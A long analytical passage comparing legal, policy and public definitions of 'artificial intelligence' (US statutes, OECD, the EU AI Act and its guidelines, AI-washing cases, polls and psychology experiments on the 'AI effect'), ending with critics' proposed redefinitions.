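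People who draft policy are harder to survey, so the team read 40 of their English-language documents about AI, taken from an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, so the 57% figure for definitions that emphasise human likeness comes from the others. As a cruder check, the team searched for the word "human", which appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions.

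The gap is probably real but modest. Someone choosing among the four samples at random would pick an ideal one half the time, and 18 definitions are very few. The grid also has no cell for techniques, so the team filed Google's "computer programming that learns and adapts" under ideal thought, although it is closer to describing a method. The documents were guidance from governments, companies and non-profit groups, with no fines for ignoring it.

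Krafft and colleagues recommended that policymakers adopt a definition published in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines an AI system as a machine that serves "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. They liked it because it covers technology already in use, such as licence plate readers, and makes clear that people set the goals. The definition follows the sense-decide-act pattern but doesn't mention sensing.

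### Three American definitions

Congress defined AI in five ways in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reproduces the list.

| Part | What it covers, shortened | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that cope with unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience | Partly sense-decide-act, partly technique-based |
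| 2 | Systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning or similar abilities | Human-comparative |
| 3 | Systems meant to think or act like a human | Human-comparative |
| 4 | A set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task | Technique-based |
| 5 | Systems meant to act rationally, including software agents and robots | Sense-decide-act |

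Parts 3 and 5 follow Russell and Norvig's grid closely. A system has to fit only one part, so the list is so broad that a pocket calculator might qualify under part 2. This breadth did little harm in a section that organised the Defense Department's own work on AI, because companies had nothing to lose by being covered.

Congress evidently considered the matter unsettled, since the same section ordered the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition within a year. The *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* defined AI by comparison with humans, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that "normally require human intelligence".

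The word "normally" makes this definition less stable than Minsky's, which depends only on what a task *would* require of a person. If "normally" refers to how people currently get the work done, software that transcribes phone calls was AI while typists did that work and stopped being AI once software took over. The department probably meant what Minsky meant, but a lawyer could argue that "normally" refers to current practice.

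In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress instead copied the OECD's definition almost word for word. The Act added that AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. President Biden's main executive order on AI in 2023 and President Trump's in January 2025 relied on this definition.

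The five-part list also remained in use. In March 2024, the White House budget office told federal agencies to use it when deciding which of their systems needed safeguards. The office said no system was too simple to count, whatever the type of model, but it excluded software whose behaviour depends only on rules people have written.

### The European list of 2021

The European Commission began with techniques. Its proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, defined an AI system as software that generates outputs for human-defined objectives and that its makers developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, sets out this wording. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three groups:

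- machine learning of every kind, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and programs that draw conclusions from stored facts
- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

With a list like this, developers can tell whether their software counts as AI from the methods they used, and an inspector can check by reading the code and development records. Nobody has to decide whether a task requires intelligence or whether a thermostat has a goal. The classification also doesn't depend on how well the software performs, so a chess program that searches through moves remains AI after it beats the world champion. In principle, such a list therefore resists the AI effect at least as well as any other definition.

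The third group was so broad that it covered fitting a straight line to a set of sales figures, which is a statistical approach, and finding the shortest round for a delivery van, which is optimisation. Christofides's *The EU wants to regulate statistics* made this complaint in its title. Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) agreed that the list included everything, but welcomed this. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) also noted how broad the terms were, and reported that compliance could add around 10 per cent to the cost of a high-risk system.

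These complaints were somewhat exaggerated, because the proposal imposed heavy duties only on certain uses. A supermarket that used regression to forecast its milk sales would have had an AI system under the proposal, but almost no obligations as a result.

A list of techniques also goes out of date. One drawn up in 1990 would have featured expert systems prominently and might not have mentioned the methods behind current chatbots. The Commission planned for this by giving itself the power to amend the annex without a new law, which may be why *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal, calls the definition "technology-neutral". But a new method would still have gone unregulated until the Commission added it.

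The member states and the European Parliament both moved away from the list. In November 2021, the country chairing the member states' negotiations proposed that a system should also have to "infer" how to achieve its objectives. A year later the member states removed the annex, dropping its statistical group and moving the other two into the definition itself. The Parliament preferred wording close to the OECD's. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) traces this change from a definition based on methods to one based on function.

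### Article 3(1) and the word "infers"

The final definition, in Article 3(1) of the 2024 Act, has seven elements. Most of them match the OECD's revised definition of November 2023.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Adapts after deployment | Not mentioned | Varies | Optional |
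| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same as OECD 2023 |
| Effect on surroundings | Influences real or virtual environments | Can influence physical or virtual ones | The same as OECD 2023 |

The OECD added "content" to the outputs listed in its definition of an AI system a year after ChatGPT appeared. It also dropped the requirement that people define the system's objectives, which lets the definition cover systems that learn goals from their training data.

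Six of the seven elements of the definition exclude hardly anything. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "machine-based" widely enough to include quantum computers and even biological systems that compute. Software is autonomous enough if it produces an output that nobody has exactly specified, even if a person types in every input. A pocket calculator seems to meet this test, since nobody stored the product of 348 and 27 in it beforehand. A system doesn't have to adapt, because the Act says only that it "may" do so.

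The definition therefore depends on the word "infers". The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how a system is built. A spam filter, for example, infers how to sort messages because its method comes from thousands of emails that people have labelled. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, contrasts this with "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Engineers often use "infer" for what a finished model does when it turns an input into an output, but a calculator does something similar, so that meaning would not separate AI from other software.

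The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the two families of techniques that allow a system to infer. These were the first two groups in the discarded annex. In explaining the second family, the Commission repeats the annex's examples almost word for word and adds "search and optimisation methods" from the third group. Of the annex's techniques, only statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation are missing. The Commission also writes that the element of autonomy concerns how a system interacts with its environment "rather than a choice of a specific technique", but in practice one still has to ask how the system was built.

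That question is hard to answer for the second family, because people write an expert system's rules. The Commission calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI, but later in the same document it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart. Meinel and colleagues conclude that the criterion of inference remains vague when applied to real software, and would ask instead how far people can control the system.

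### What the guidelines exclude

The European Commission (2025) first issued these guidelines in February 2025, and formally adopted them in July with the exclusions worded the same. They describe four groups of systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may nevertheless fall outside the definition:

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation.** One example is a learned model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating what happens inside clouds.
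- **Basic data processing.** This includes ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and charts of last month's sales.
- **Classical heuristics.** These are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long.
- **Simple prediction.** A program might forecast tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

The chess example belongs to the third group. The Commission writes that a chess program using minimax and a heuristic evaluation function "can assess board positions without requiring prior learning from data". It does not say outright that such a program is not AI, but the program is the group's only example, under a heading about systems outside the definition, and the next sentence contrasts heuristic methods with "AI systems that learn from experience".

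Deep Blue, with its minimax search and largely hand-built evaluation, comes close to this description. Samuel's checkers player of 1959 also used minimax, but it adjusted its own weights, so it has a better claim to be an AI system under European law. The law may therefore cover a program that played like a decent novice, but it probably excludes the machine that beat Kasparov. This result makes sense if AI means software that has worked out part of its method from data, though it would be absurd if AI meant impressive performance.

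But the Commission does not consistently use learning as the test. It excludes the cloud model in the first group, which learns from data. It concedes that some systems in the fourth group technically use machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule would perform as well. Its general reason for excluding all four groups is their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output", although Article 3(1) makes adapting after deployment optional.

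The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission promises to update them as needed (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*). Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, and it appears not to have interpreted Article 3(1) yet, though a district court in Sofia has given it several opportunities. The questions in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (EUR-Lex, 2025) concern a customer's right to know how a telephone company's software generated a bill. In December 2025, the Court rejected a later request involving the same company and customer as manifestly inadmissible (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

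A third, more promising case concerns software that simulates a road accident from data an expert has entered, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asked whether this software could be a high-risk AI system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* still listed the case as pending in August 2026. It notes that, read literally, the high-risk category covers software used by or for a judicial authority, and an expert witness is not a judicial authority. The EU court could therefore answer without deciding whether the software is AI.

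Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, changing the meaning of "safety component" but not the definition in Article 3(1), according to the amending text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### A credit score built three ways

The legal definition of AI matters for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The duties for such uses now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Act, only lenders whose scoring software counts as AI will have to manage its risks, document it and arrange human oversight.

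Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on three facts: whether they earn over €30,000, have held the same job for five years, and have missed a payment in the past year. It could build the score in three ways. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Fixed rules.** Experienced staff award 10 points for the income and 5 for the job, and subtract 20 for a missed payment. The lender approves anyone with at least 5 points.
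2. **Fitted regression.** A program studies 50,000 past loans and finds the weights that best predict who failed to repay. The result is a formula for the probability of default, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −2 − 0.8 × income − 0.5 × job + 1.6 × missed payment. Each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The lender approves anyone whose *p* is below 10%.
3. **Neural network.** A network learns from the same loans but uses several hundred facts about each borrower, and nobody can easily read its reasons from its weights.

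An applicant with a good income and a steady job who missed one payment gets 10 + 5 − 20 = −5 points under the fixed rules, so the lender refuses. The regression gives *z* = −2 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 1.6 = −1.7 and a default probability of about 15%, so the lender refuses again. The two versions give the same decision for all eight possible combinations of the three facts.

| Text | Fixed rules | Regression | Neural network |
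|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2019 | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| US Defense Department strategy | Yes, if judging borrowers normally requires human intelligence | Same condition | Same condition |
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US act of 2020 | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| EU draft with Annex I, 2021 | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act with recital 12 | No | Probably | Yes |
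| Commission guidelines | No | Disputed | Yes |

The Defense Department's definition treats all three versions the same because they do the same job. The OECD's 2019 definition covers the fixed rules because it requires only a machine that makes recommendations or decisions towards somebody's objective. The 2020 act's definition is narrower because it also requires automated analysis that produces a model.

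Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how the Commission's guidelines treat regression. The disputed sentence excludes systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) calls this exclusion surprisingly explicit. ailawdecoded's *What Is an AI System, Actually?* concludes that a logistic regression with fixed coefficients is not an AI system, even when it estimates a borrower's probability of default.

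The Irish Council for Civil Liberties takes the opposite view in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. It argues that the exclusion covers software that makes calculations faster, and that a regression used to make decisions about people remains within the Act. This is the better reading because the Commission's other examples in that group are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, and recital 12 includes approaches that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives", which is what the lender's regression does. But a lender could still quote the guidelines to argue that its regression falls outside the Act.

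Such a lender could also multiply the regression's weights by ten, reverse their signs and print the result as a table: 8 points for the income, 5 for the job, minus 16 for a missed payment, and approval at 2 points or more. The table makes the same decisions as the regression but looks like the rules the staff invented. It should arguably still count as AI, because a program chose the numbers and the rules were therefore not defined "solely" by people. But an inspector could not tell from the finished code that a program chose them, which weakens the main argument for defining AI by technique. Meinel and colleagues warn of this kind of evasion, in which a rule-based system contains the results of statistical methods.

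### Whether the exclusions follow risk or familiarity

One remark in the Commission's guidelines could be read as writing the AI effect into law. The Commission suggests that a system may be doing only basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". By that test, a method can stop counting as AI just because it has been in use for a long time, and losing the label would have legal consequences.

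The chess example is weaker evidence. A test that requires learning from data would have excluded Deep Blue even when it beat Kasparov. The Commission did change its position, since it listed search methods without qualification in 2021 and excluded a chess program that uses search in 2025. But complaints that the list was too broad explain the change much better than anything a chess program had achieved in the meantime.

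The Commission does not apply the test of age consistently either. It uses a spam filter to illustrate machine learning, although spam filters that learned from examples had been ordinary software for about twenty years. It also counts early expert systems as AI, and those are older still.

The alternative explanation is that the Commission wanted to spare harmless software, a sensible aim that the Act already achieves by other means. The Commission writes that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because the Act regulates only certain practices and uses, along with general-purpose models. Calling a sales spreadsheet AI would place almost no burden on its owner. Excluding a system from the definition matters most when its use is high-risk, such as in decisions about bail or loans, where a simple or old method can do as much harm as a complicated or new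 one. Meinel and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

Simplicity has some value to the person affected, because a refused borrower can check a three-line points table, while even an expert might be unable to follow the neural network. It is therefore reasonable to require more paperwork for the network, but lawmakers can make that distinction within the Act. Its rules on training data already apply only in part to high-risk systems developed without training.

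Other laws also protect the borrower without relying on a definition of AI. EU Law Radar describes the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculated scores for banks. The Court held that calculating such a score automatically is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the bank "draws strongly on" it. That reasoning could apply to all three versions of the lender's score.

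The strongest reason to worry about the remark on age is that its effect could change as techniques become familiar. Neural networks are new to many lenders now, but in twenty years they may be as familiar as regression is today. Applied literally, the remark would then count in favour of excluding a neural credit score from the Act, even if the network and its effect on borrowers had not changed. However, the remark is only one indication in a non-binding document, and the Commission could delete it at the next update.

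## How people have used the word AI since 2012: marketing, surveys and experiments

Except in law, no official decides what counts as AI, and companies call their products whatever they think will sell. Many avoided the term "AI" in the years before 2006 but were competing to use it a decade later.

### The name comes back

The use of the word AI began to change in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet competition. Programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. All five of their network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They presented this as a result in object recognition and machine learning, but businesses called such work AI. Facebook opened an AI research laboratory in December 2013. Google bought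 the start-up DeepMind a month later and renamed its own research division Google AI in 2018.

People became more willing to call image recognition AI after this success, so technology does not always lose that name once it works. In the 2000s, people who worked on neural networks mostly called their subject machine learning, and the public came to know it as AI only after it started to work well.

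People have also applied the name AI to much simpler software. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, calls this loose usage "Zeitgeist AI" and says it can cover anything from statistics and apps to the internet. Rehak's examples from political debate include table reservation systems and climate models. A 2022 German report that Rehak quotes found that public bodies often described projects using conventional software as AI-based. This usage reverses the AI effect by extending the name to things that had lost it or never had it.

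### Counting AI start-ups

MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm, made the best-known attempt to check whether companies labelled as AI start-ups used AI. For *The State of AI 2019* (2019), researchers individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries and found "evidence of AI material to a company's value proposition" in 1,580 (56%). The firm rounded this to 60%, and news reports soon announced that 40% of Europe's AI start-ups did not use AI.

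The count doesn't show that, because MMC tested whether AI was material to a company's business. A delivery company that used machine learning only to forecast demand might fail that test, because customers were paying for the deliveries. The firm's publicity was less precise than its report. Cambridge Network's *New research identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’* describes the 40% as companies with "little evidence of AI", without mentioning whether the AI was material to the business.

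It is also unclear who was exaggerating. The Quint, drawing on a report in *Forbes*, says that the label often came from outside websites that classify companies, although MMC's head of research thought most of the start-ups would have known how others classified them. The start-ups had a reason not to object, because according to the business school HEC Paris, companies labelled as AI start-ups could attract 15% to 50% more funding than other technology firms.

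The result also depends on what MMC meant by AI. According to HEC Paris, the study defined AI by comparison with humans, as "computer systems that can perform tasks, normally requiring human intelligence". MMC's report describes AI as hardware or software whose behaviour "appears intelligent", includes early expert systems, and then says that the current excitement is about machine learning. A start-up selling a good set of handwritten rules for tax returns could qualify under either definition, but fail if the reviewers were looking for machine learning.

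Not all of the growth was relabelling. MMC found that about one in 50 new European start-ups embraced AI in 2013 and that one in twelve made it central to their business by 2018. The firm also predicted that the distinction between AI companies and other software companies would "blur and then disappear" as AI spread, so that companies would lose the name, like technologies under the AI effect. This has not happened so far. Investors evidently still think the distinction is worth making. AI start-ups received 64% of American start-up funding in the first half of 2025, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 encyclopedia article by the linguist Emily Bender.

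### AI washing

Exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI is now called *AI washing*, by analogy with "greenwashing", making false claims about being good for the environment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, announced its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed for several years that it fed its clients' data into machine-learning models that helped to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim it could not support. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

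In two cases from 2025, people were doing work that customers or investors thought a machine was doing. In January the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a speech system for taking drive-through orders. The company had said that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders still needed a human to step in. In April federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the app automated effectively none of them and that contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

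A third type of case involves real AI but a false claim about how well it works. Also in April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing found the tool was 53% accurate on ordinary writing, barely better than chance.

The regulators did not have to define AI in any of these cases. They only had to show that a specific claim was false, such as the claim that the software used clients' data or that nobody was typing in the orders. A company that fits a straight line to its sales figures and advertises the result as AI would be much harder to prosecute. It could have cited the European Commission's 2021 list of techniques, or some textbooks, in its defence. AI-washing law therefore applies to false claims about products and hardly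 affects the looser usage that Rehak complains about.

Bender lists Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers leave without stopping at a till, among supposedly automatic systems that were run by workers in India. Amazon disputes this, saying that its reviewers labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. Most AI systems need some people to label examples and correct mistakes, so the presence of workers does not by itself prove that the AI is fake. That depends on how much of the customer's task the workers do and what the company has said about it.

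### Do people recognise AI in everyday products?

While companies were putting the name AI on more products, pollsters found that many people did not apply it to products they already used. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, reported on a six-question quiz that the Pew Research Center gave to 11,004 American adults in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Each question had one correct answer, three wrong ones and a "not sure" option. One question, reproduced in Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, began "Thinking about customer service, which of the following uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" The wrong answers included a page of frequently asked questions and an online feedback survey.

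| Correct answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Email services that identify spam | 51% |

Only 30% got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer. These figures may overstate what people knew, because the quiz was multiple choice. If everyone who didn't know the answer about email had guessed at random, a score of 51% would mean that only about 35% knew it. The true figure is probably between the two, since people could also say that they were not sure. A person could also work out the answer about fitness trackers by elimination, because the alternatives were thermometers, home COVID-19 tests and pulse oximeters, which clip on a finger to measure oxygen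 in the blood.

The spam filter may have come last more because it works out of sight than because it is old. It is one of the oldest and most familiar technologies on the list, so its position fits the AI effect. But online shops have recommended products for about as long as email services have had filters that learn, and 64% of people recognised those recommendations, which appear on the screen, as AI.

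Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six answers right, compared with 14% of those who had not gone beyond high school. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that knowing more about technology makes people stop calling it AI, because the quiz tested whether people knew what experts call AI, and someone can know that without knowing how a spam filter works.

The polling company Gallup (2025) surveyed about 4,000 American adults in late 2024 and announced the results the following January. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) reports that an estimated 99% had used at least one product containing AI in the past week. These products included navigation apps, virtual assistants and social media. However, 64% did not realise that they had used AI. Tech Brew (2025) mistakenly reported that 64% had said they used AI, when the correct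 figure was 36%. Gallup ran the survey with Telescope, which Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, describes as an AI investor and Tech Brew describes as a nonprofit foundation.

Tech Brew also reports that the survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". This is nearly the same as the US Defense Department's 2018 definition, and the word "normally" causes the same problem. People normally leave route-finding to their phones, so someone who took the definition literally could know exactly how a navigation app works, say that it is not AI, and be counted by Gallup as unaware.

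Pew and Gallup each measured people's recognition of AI only once, so neither survey can show that anyone stopped calling anything AI. Three people who use a navigation app might all tell a pollster that they have not used AI this week, for different reasons. The first doesn't know that the app uses any AI techniques. The second knows how the app finds a route but never thought of route-finding as AI. The third learned route-finding in an AI course in the 1980s and has since come to think of it as ordinary software. Only the third shows the AI effect. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask people what they used to call the technology, or ask comparable samples the same question over many years.

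In other surveys, reported AI use depends heavily on the wording of the question. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 28% of American adults used "AI tools" at least once a week. It also cites a Pew survey in which 57% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, although only 33% had ever used an AI chatbot. People may think of chatbots when asked about "tools" but include background software when asked how often they "interact" with AI.

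The Pew figures are also some evidence against the idea that the public saves the name "AI" for the newest technology. 57% of adults said they interact with AI several times a week, but only 33% said they had ever used a chatbot, so at least 24% must have had something else in mind. They may have been thinking of voice assistants or recommendations, which were both familiar before ChatGPT. The overall figure had also hardly changed from December 2022, when it was 55%.

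### Experiments on moving the goalposts

Surveys record what people say about AI at one moment. Psychologists have also tried to change people's opinions. They had some people read about advances in AI and others read about something else, then compared the two groups' answers.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University began with an observation about Go. When people discussed AlphaGo's victories, the two noticed, they often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still could not do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they tested this:

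1. They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things that AI can also do to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.
2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the others, so the division held up.
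3. They had about 800 other people read one of two articles. One was called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other was about the remarkable attributes of trees.
4. They asked these people how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this "the AI Effect". Three more experiments examined other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted to hear, or the same result coming from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms. In the last experiment, just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect. The whole project involved 5,111 people.

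The name can be confusing because this AI effect differs from the one McCorduck and Tesler complained about. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, not what should be called AI or whether a machine is intelligent. A person could decide that love matters more to being human than they had thought and still regard AlphaGo as a brilliant player.

In the experiments, people who had just read about AI's progress considered logic and language as essential to being human as other participants did, according to the researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The researchers had expected them to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, much as Tesler thought people did out of vanity.

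That is a serious problem for the vanity explanation, but it does not refute it. The participants already knew that computers could calculate and store information, so people may have downgraded those abilities decades earlier, leaving nothing for a short article to add. The participants also took part in the months before ChatGPT became famous. It would be worth repeating the study with abilities machines have acquired more recently, such as writing a good short story, and asking how much intelligence each one takes.

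*Moving the Goal Posts*, a later preprint, comes closer to showing a change of standards. It examines discussions in art forums on Reddit and reviews on Artnet, an art website. After ChatGPT's release, people who judged art there gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment, participants who first judged a sculpture made by AI gave more weight to such criteria when they went on to judge one made by a person. The experiment is the stronger evidence, because several popular image generators had appeared in the months before ChatGPT, so the timing of the change in the forums doesn't clearly isolate one cause. Even the experiment concerns standards for good art, which people can change without changing their standards for intelligence.

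Exposure to AI can also make human abilities seem less special. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) more highly after reading text written by language models than before, but thought both were less unique to humans. Santoro and Monin asked different questions, so the two results need not conflict, although they seem to. Someone can consider feelings more essential to being human and also less exclusive to humans, just as warm blood is essential to dogs without being unique to them.

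### What happens when people learn how a machine works

None of these experiments tests Turing's 1948 suggestion that people stop seeing intelligence in a thing once they have found out its rules. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, similarly said in his 1966 paper on the program that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". ELIZA's rules were simple. It could answer "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase. Bender recounts that Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, and that people's reactions shocked him. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and some psychologists hoped to use it to make therapy more widely available. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that explaining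 a program does not always stop people from seeing intelligence in it.

Some newer evidence supports Weizenbaum's view. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, largely because it seems magical to them. But they did not think AI was more capable. Awe is apparently separate from a high opinion of a machine's abilities, which is closer to what most people mean by calling it intelligent.

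*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), a study of whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral, includes an indirect test. In one pilot study, 331 British adults each read one of two accounts of what experts supposedly think. The optimistic account said that AI would probably surpass human intelligence and that chatbots answer new questions by complex reasoning. The pessimistic account described the same chatbots as "just repeating words back to us without really understanding". Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how intelligent AI would be in the near future. The average rating was 6.13 among those who read the optimistic account and 4.21 among those who read the pessimistic one.

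The standardised difference, *d*, was 1.47. This statistic is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. In a second pilot, 374 people read about OmegaAI, an imaginary system that either suggested a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense. Its intelligence ratings averaged 5.42 when it suggested the vaccine and 3.60 when it produced nonsense, a standardised difference of 1.22.

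So a description of how chatbots work made at least as much difference as a report of success or failure. This evidence is limited, though, because the pessimistic account also told readers outright that experts considered AI "extremely unintelligent". Myers and Everett used the ratings only to check that people had taken in what they read, and participants were judging a description rather than a machine they had used.

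A better test would show everybody the same impressive conversation and ask them to rate the speaker's intelligence. Half would then read an accurate explanation of the program, and another group would read an equally mechanical account of how a human brain produces such answers. Both groups would then rate the speaker again. If both explanations lowered the ratings, people would be discounting anything they can explain, as Turing suspected. If only the explanation of the program lowered them, people would be treating machines differently, and the remaining question would be whether the difference in method justified it.

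### Critics who would redefine the word or drop it

Some critics think it is pointless to argue about which technologies no longer count as AI. Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, recommend products, match faces and generate text. In her view, the shared name lets sellers use a fluent chatbot to make unrelated products seem more credible. A customer impressed by ChatGPT may trust "AI" that claims to spot criminals from their faces, although there is no good reason to think anything can do that.

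Bender also objects to definitions that compare machines with people. She asks whether a system counts as AI if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything people can do. She also asks who decides what people can do. She declines to define AI and instead describes the purposes the idea serves, including winning funding and hiding human work.

She is right that the examples have little in common technically, but many useful words cover a mixed group. "Medicine" includes aspirin, surgery and psychotherapy. The shared name becomes a problem when people infer from it that success in one part is evidence for success in another. Her claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems has also become less true. A single chatbot can now translate, transcribe speech, describe a photograph and write code, though the software that recommends films or matches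 faces is usually still separate.

If Bender is right, a technology loses very little when people stop calling it AI, since its new name will probably describe it better. But the other form of the AI effect would remain, because people can ask whether a chess program deserves credit for intelligence without using the term "AI". Bender would mostly say no, and because she has said so consistently, she is not withdrawing credit she once gave.

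Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor prefer to keep the word AI and use it more carefully. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* they suggest three questions, which Bender quotes. Does the task take a person creative effort or training? Did the developer specify the system's behaviour directly in code, or did the behaviour emerge indirectly, for example by learning from examples or searching a database? Does the system make decisions more or less autonomously, with some flexibility? These questions correspond closely to the human-comparative, technique-based and sense-decide-act definitions.

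| System | Training or creative effort? | Behaviour emerged indirectly? | Autonomous and flexible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, some schooling | No | No |
| Spam filter that learns | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Navigation app | Yes, in a strange city | Yes, if searching a map counts | Yes, if it avoids traffic |
| Current chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking all three questions avoids some silly results. The calculator passes only the first, so nobody has to call it AI. The questions don't settle whether a spam filter, which passes two, is AI, but they at least show what the disagreement would be about.

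The researcher Ali Alkhatib replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong thing. In a 2024 essay he defines AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals", towards centralised power. This definition concerns what a system does to the people subject to it, regardless of who wrote the code or how. A borrower refused by a bank's software is in the same position however the software works, so Alkhatib has a point about what regulators should care about. But his definition of AI works badly, because it seems to exclude a hobbyist's chess program and could include a government office that does everything on paper.

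In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Guest (2025) defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do some human cognitive labour, however little. An abacus counts as AI under this definition because it takes over part of mental arithmetic. So does an alarm clock, because it replaced the knocker-up, a person paid to wake workers.

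Guest then sorts these relationships by their effect on people's skills. In *enhancement* people gain skills, in *replacement* their skills stay the same, and in *displacement* they lose skills or never acquire them. The same device can fall into different groups. A calculator does little harm to an adult who can already add, but when a child uses one instead of learning to add, that is displacement.

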